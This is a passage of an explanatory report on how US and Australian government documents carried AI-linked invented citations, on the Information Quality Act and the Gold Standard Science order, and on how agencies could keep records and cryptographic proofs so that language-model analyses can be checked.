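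These checks took patience but no special access. Studies that exist but don't support the claim are harder to catch, because someone has to read them. The MAHA report cited one review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but the review hadn't looked at therapy. It also cited a study of college students as evidence about children's sleep. NOTUS found these errors by asking the researchers, so there may be others it missed.

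In a story republished by the Daily Herald as *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, the Washington Post reported that some web addresses in the footnotes contained a tag that marks the use of OpenAI's software. At least 37 footnotes appeared more than once, and at least 21 links were dead. The tag is strong evidence that somebody collected those references with an OpenAI tool. It doesn't show that AI wrote the text or invented the seven sources, although inventing a plausible title and crediting it to a real expert is a typical language-model error. PolitiFact (2025) reported that press secretary Karoline Leavitt, when asked whether the commission had used AI, referred the question to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). PBS reported that Kennedy refused to say who had written the report.

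Leavitt called the problems "formatting issues." A formatting error, such as a wrong page number, still leaves a real source to find. HHS said that it had corrected minor errors and that the substance was unchanged. That may be true of claims that have other evidence, but a claim that stays the same after losing its only source was not based on that source.

The White House replaced the file repeatedly on the day the story came out. In a follow-up article, NOTUS counted at least 18 changed citations, including all seven nonexistent ones. Some of the replacements were wrong too. The new source on therapy covered only adults, according to its author. For the claim about asthma drugs, the White House substituted a real study by Harold Farber of one Medicaid program in Texas. Farber had already told NOTUS that applying it to the whole country would be "a tremendous leap of faith."

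An earlier version had noted five corrections inside the citations. After the NOTUS story, officials stopped marking changes and deleted the old notes. Readers could still work out what had changed because the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, kept copies.

### Deloitte's partial refund

A few weeks later, Australia's employment department published a 237-page report, for which it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte A$440,000, on an IT system that automatically penalizes welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book by a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford, that he had never heard of. He found up to 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a federal judge, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025).

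Deloitte didn't answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had caused the errors. Letters later released under Australia's freedom-of-information law, in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* (2025), show that Deloitte told the finance department it had used generative AI to summarize a court case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Tania Rishniw, a senior official at the employment department, objected that nobody had told her department the cause. The employment department had approved AI only for analyzing computer code.

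She asked Deloitte to repay the final installment of A$97,587, about 22% of the price, and Deloitte agreed. It corrected the report and stood by its findings. In its letter listing the changes, Deloitte said that the new version discloses the approved use of AI on code but didn't mention disclosing the use on citations. In October its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologized and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte (2025)).

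Rishniw got an explanation because she had a contract, a named supplier and a payment to reclaim. Readers of the MAHA report had none of these, and the White House didn't explain how the false citations got into it.

### What the Information Quality Act requires

Congress passed the Information Quality Act in 2000 as a short provision in a spending bill. The act required the White House budget office (OMB) to write quality guidelines for the information federal agencies publish. It also required agencies to write their own guidelines and to let affected people ask for corrections.

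OMB's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002) require all published information to be accurate, clear, complete and unbiased. A citation to a nonexistent study fails that test. Scientific, financial or statistical information with a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private decisions counts as "influential" and must also be "capable of being substantially reproduced." The agency generally has to reveal enough for a qualified outsider to run the same data through the same method and get a similar result, within an acceptable margin of error. That margin should be smaller for more important information. The agency doesn't have to repeat the analysis itself before publishing it.

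OMB thought the main benefit of reproducibility was letting the public see how much a result depends on the agency's choices, rather than catching mistakes. The hypothetical benefits agency could get figures from about $110 million to more than $1 billion from the same records by changing its threshold, and an outsider who could repeat the analysis would quickly discover that.

Privacy and trade secrets can override the duty to release data and methods, but the agency then has to run "especially rigorous robustness checks" and document them. It must always disclose its specific data sources, quantitative methods and assumptions. The White House's Fraud Ledger offers mostly the phrase "through data analysis," which falls far short of that requirement. Independent checks are still possible when data are confidential. OMB cites a study linking air pollution to deaths that a separate team reanalyzed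 under the original researchers' confidentiality rules.

OMB updated the rules in 2019. Vought (2019), in *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act*, told agencies to publish the computer code behind their analyses where law and policy allow. For results from machine learning, he required at minimum transparency about the algorithms, parameters and assumptions. A footnote extends the guidelines to current and future forms of AI. (Vought was then OMB's acting director, and in 2025 he signed the memo on high-impact AI.)

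Formally, the rules have for years required an influential fraud total from an AI model to be reproducible, but they have two large gaps. One is that they exclude press releases, where agencies often announce such totals. They do cover web pages, so the same figure could be exempt in a press release but covered in a report on the agency's site.

The other gap is the definition of "influential." Vought's memo counts information used in a policy decision as influential only if the decision would be hard to reach without it. Officials who had already decided to cut a program could say that a fraud total merely supported their decision. Agencies also have discretion to define the term.

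Under the 2019 memo, each agency that contributes to a joint dashboard such as the Fraud Ledger is responsible for the quality of its own part. Even if the task force that runs the Ledger is exempt as a White House unit, a reader could ask the Small Business Administration (SBA) to correct or substantiate its $122.9 billion figure.

### Filing a request for correction

The request goes to the agency that published the information, under the procedure in that agency's own guidelines. It should identify the exact statement, say where it appeared, explain which quality standard it fails and include evidence. OMB's *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2023), a set of answers to agencies' questions, lists what a request can challenge:

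- errors of fact, or facts attributed to the wrong source
- errors in the data
- misuse of statistical or laboratory techniques
- any statement of knowledge that is inconsistent with OMB's guidelines

A request for correction can't be used to argue about policy. "SBA should not pursue small debts" would fail, but "SBA's total counts these loans twice" is a proper request. The person filing should be ready to explain how the error affects them, because the law allows "affected persons" to seek corrections. They should also check whether they have already raised the point in a public comment, since the agency can answer a repeated complaint by citing its earlier reply.

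The agency has 120 days to respond, unless the requester agrees to wait longer. Vought added this deadline because agencies had often taken a year or more. The response should answer each argument about the data. The requester can appeal, and the people who wrote the first response must not decide the appeal. Agencies also have to show OMB their draft responses before sending them, which is awkward if the White House promoted the figure.

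An agency that finds an error still decides how much correction is appropriate. Few people request corrections. In fiscal years 2010 to 2014, 16 of the 30 agencies that GAO reviewed received a total of 87 requests, and most led to no correction, according to GAO's *Information Quality Act*. The National Archives' *Information Quality Correction Requests* page lists no requests for fiscal 2021 through 2025.

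### Why courts don't enforce it

In 2003 the Salt Institute, a trade association, and the US Chamber of Commerce asked a federal health institute to correct its statements that eating less salt lowers everyone's blood pressure. They believed this was true only of some groups and wanted the raw data from two studies to test it. The health institute treated the petition as a freedom-of-information request and denied it.

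The groups sued and lost. Luttig (2006), in *Salt Institute v. Leavitt*, wrote for a federal appeals court that the act "creates no legal rights in any third parties." It orders OMB to write guidelines and specifies what they should contain. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have suffered an injury, and the violation of a legal right can count as one. Since the act gives nobody a right to information or to its correctness, the groups had no injury and the court could not decide their case. Luttig contrasted this with election law, which requires the election commission to make certain reports public.

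Later cases failed on narrower grounds. The D.C. Circuit (2010) upheld the dismissal of a small-cigar maker's claim because the guidelines don't cover an agency's rulings in individual disputes. In *Harkonen v. USDOJ* (2015), a doctor sought correction of a Justice Department press release about him, and the Ninth Circuit held that the department could exclude press releases from its guidelines. The judges left open whether courts can ever review decisions under the act, as the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, a group that favors such review, has pointed out. Agencies' own guidelines offer little more to rely on. The Treasury Department's *Information Quality Guidelines* state that they are not intended to be legally binding.

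The Heritage Foundation's *Government Misinformation* argues that the lack of court review keeps the act from holding agencies to the truth and discourages people from filing requests. The Center for Progressive Reform welcomed the salt ruling because it sees the act as a tool for businesses to block regulation. Both have a point. A right to sue would let a falsely accused home care company challenge a fraud total, but also let the salt industry keep a health warning in court for years. Congress could limit the right to people or groups that an official claim accuses of wrongdoing, which would exclude most health and safety information.

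### The Gold Standard Science order

On May 23, 2025, the day after the MAHA report came out, Trump signed an executive order titled *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It requires federal science to be reproducible, transparent, open about errors and uncertainty, collaborative, skeptical of its own assumptions, falsifiable, fairly peer-reviewed, accepting of negative results and free of conflicts of interest.

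The order borrows the idea of influential information from the 2002 guidelines. Agencies must publish the data and analyses behind such information as far as practicable, along with the models they used and the models' source code. Staff need written permission from the agency head to withhold such a model under FOIA's Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberations. The order's definition of scientific information includes statistics, so a fraud estimate might qualify, which would help someone requesting the prompt behind a published total.

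But the order exempts risk models that agencies use to guide enforcement or choose its targets. This covers models that flag benefit recipients for investigation, so an agency could keep such a model secret while announcing a total based on its flags.

Each agency head names a senior appointee to handle alleged violations of the order. The appointee can have scientific information corrected and refer employees for discipline. Outsiders can't sue under the order.

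Thousands of scientists signed an open letter opposing the order. They mainly objected that political appointees would decide which science broke the rules and could punish the researchers who produced it. Few objected to reproducibility or transparency as goals. The order also told agencies to drop the Biden administration's changes to their scientific integrity policies, including some that protected researchers from political interference. Critics also worried that officials could dismiss good studies that nobody can repeat, such as research on an oil spill.

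Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, defended the order as a response to falling trust in science and to the many published findings that other researchers have failed to replicate. Those problems are real, and scientists had been asking for open data and code long before 2025. But the order is weak because it depends on officials applying it to their own side. Six days after Trump signed it, the White House was replacing the MAHA report's citations without marking the changes.

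### Why a language model's analysis is hard to repeat

None of these rules covers how to reproduce the work of a language model, which is harder than rerunning a spreadsheet. The main difficulty is that the model may no longer exist, because agencies usually use commercial models over the internet and the company can update or retire them. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 on the same questions about whether numbers were prime. The March 2023 version got 84% right and the June version 51%. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's main model within days because it flattered users too much. An agency that had used ChatGPT that week could not have repeated its analysis a month later, even with the same prompt. A checker therefore needs more than the prompts, which were published in the humanities grants case.

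The same model can also give different answers to the same question. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and chat products usually choose among them with some randomness. Programmers can turn this randomness off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely token, but the answers can still vary.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained why a model can give different answers to the same prompt. They asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said he was born in "Queens, New York," and eight said "New York City."

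The answers differed because of other people's traffic. A server processes requests in groups, and the size of the group affects the order in which its chips add numbers. Computers round as they go, so a different order can change the last digits. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that tiny change can decide between them, and everything after that may differ. He's team rewrote the software so that group size made no difference, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In one speed test, the improved version took about 60% longer than the standard software.

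Rounding alone shouldn't change a fraud total much, since it affects only cases where the model's scores for two answers were nearly tied. An agency can measure the effect by running a few thousand records ten times, then publish the range. The 2002 standard requires only similar results, so a small range would satisfy it. A large range would show that the headline figure depended partly on chance.

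### What an agency has to keep

A language-model analysis is checkable later only if the agency saves these at the time:

- **Model version.** The exact name and date of the version, since "ChatGPT" covers many models. If the agency uses a model whose files anyone can download, it should keep a copy.
- **Prompt.** The full text, including any hidden system instructions and the earlier wordings that staff tried.
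- **Settings.** The temperature, limits on length, and any tools the model could use, such as web search.
- **Inputs.** The records exactly as the model received them. The contract tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs read only the first 10,000 characters, which nobody could tell from the full contracts.
- **Outputs.** Every answer as the model gave it, including answers that staff discarded.
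- **Human edits.** Who cleared or changed each result, when and why.

Storing all this for the invented agency's million recipients, at 10 kilobytes each, would take about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone, so officials can't reasonably object that it would cost too much.

These files also make it less important to rerun the model. Even if the company had retired it, an inspector general could add up the saved flags, compare the total with the $585 million and read the reasons for a random sample. The files would also make it easy to fill in the provenance list that GovIntegrity wanted for the Fraud Ledger. For the MAHA report, such a log would show which footnotes came from a chatbot and whether anyone had opened the sources.

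### Proving what a model did without revealing it

Saved files don't help the public if they stay secret, and an agency could alter them before an auditor arrives. Cryptography offers partial answers to both problems. Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues (2017) proposed using it for government decisions in the law review article *Accountable Algorithms*. They argued that publishing source code is often impossible, because of privacy or the risk that people will game the system, and often isn't enough, because readers can't tell from the code whether the agency ran it. They thought people most need to know that the agency fixed its rules in advance and applied the same ones to everybody.

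The first tool is a commitment. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing one comma produces a completely different code. Nobody can work backward from the code to the file. An agency could publish the codes for its model, prompt and data on the day of the run. An inspector general or judge who later got the files could recompute the codes to check whether anything had changed. The agency should first add a long random number to each file so outsiders can't uncover a secret threshold by trying every likely value. Commitments cost almost nothing, and agencies could start using them now.

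The second tool, a zero-knowledge proof, lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing what went into it. The invented agency could publish a proof that the committed model, run on the committed records, flagged 58,500 people whose payments total $585 million. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the records or learning how the model works.

Creating these proofs for language models takes a lot of computation. In 2025 researchers presented zkGPT, which takes under 25 seconds to prove one run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The same year the company Polyhedra reported that its zkPyTorch software needed about 150 seconds per token for a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A graphics chip produces such a token in a small fraction of a second. Even if the agency needed only one token per recipient, a yes or a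 no, one machine would need nearly five years to create a million proofs at that speed. The strongest commercial models are much larger than this Llama, and their owners keep the parameters secret, so the owners would have to produce the proofs.

Proofs for simpler models take much less computation. In 2020 researchers took a quarter of a second to prove the result of a decision tree with about 1,000 branching points. Rotterdam's welfare model consisted of 500 smaller trees, so the city could plausibly have published a proof for everyone it scored.

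An agency that uses a language model could save computing time by proving only some of its results. It would commit to all million answers, and an outsider would then choose 400 at random for proof. At 150 seconds each, the proofs would take about 17 hours. If the agency had falsified 1% of the answers, the chance that the sample would include none of them is about 2%. The outsider has to choose after the agency commits, or the agency could falsify only the answers it knew nobody would check.

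A faster alternative is to use chips that run software in a sealed area and sign a statement of what ran there, with little loss of speed. The checker has to trust the chip and its maker. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which can extract secret keys from chips of this kind using physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. That is a serious weakness if the agency under suspicion owns the machine.

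A valid proof, like a successful rerun, would confirm the calculation behind the $585 million but not the data or the flags, so the figure could still be wrong. If a chatbot produced the MAHA report's footnotes, a proof of that could be mathematically valid even though the footnotes cite studies that don't exist.

A proof also would not reveal whether staff had tried several prompts and picked the one that produced the largest total. Such selection would be harder if the agency publicly committed to one prompt in advance and had to explain any later change.

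Commitments may be most useful for protecting a random sample. Suppose the agency publishes a code for its complete list of flags before an inspector general picks 400 of them to investigate. The agency then can't quietly remove or replace the weakest cases, and the investigators would know they were sampling the same list that produced the $585 million.
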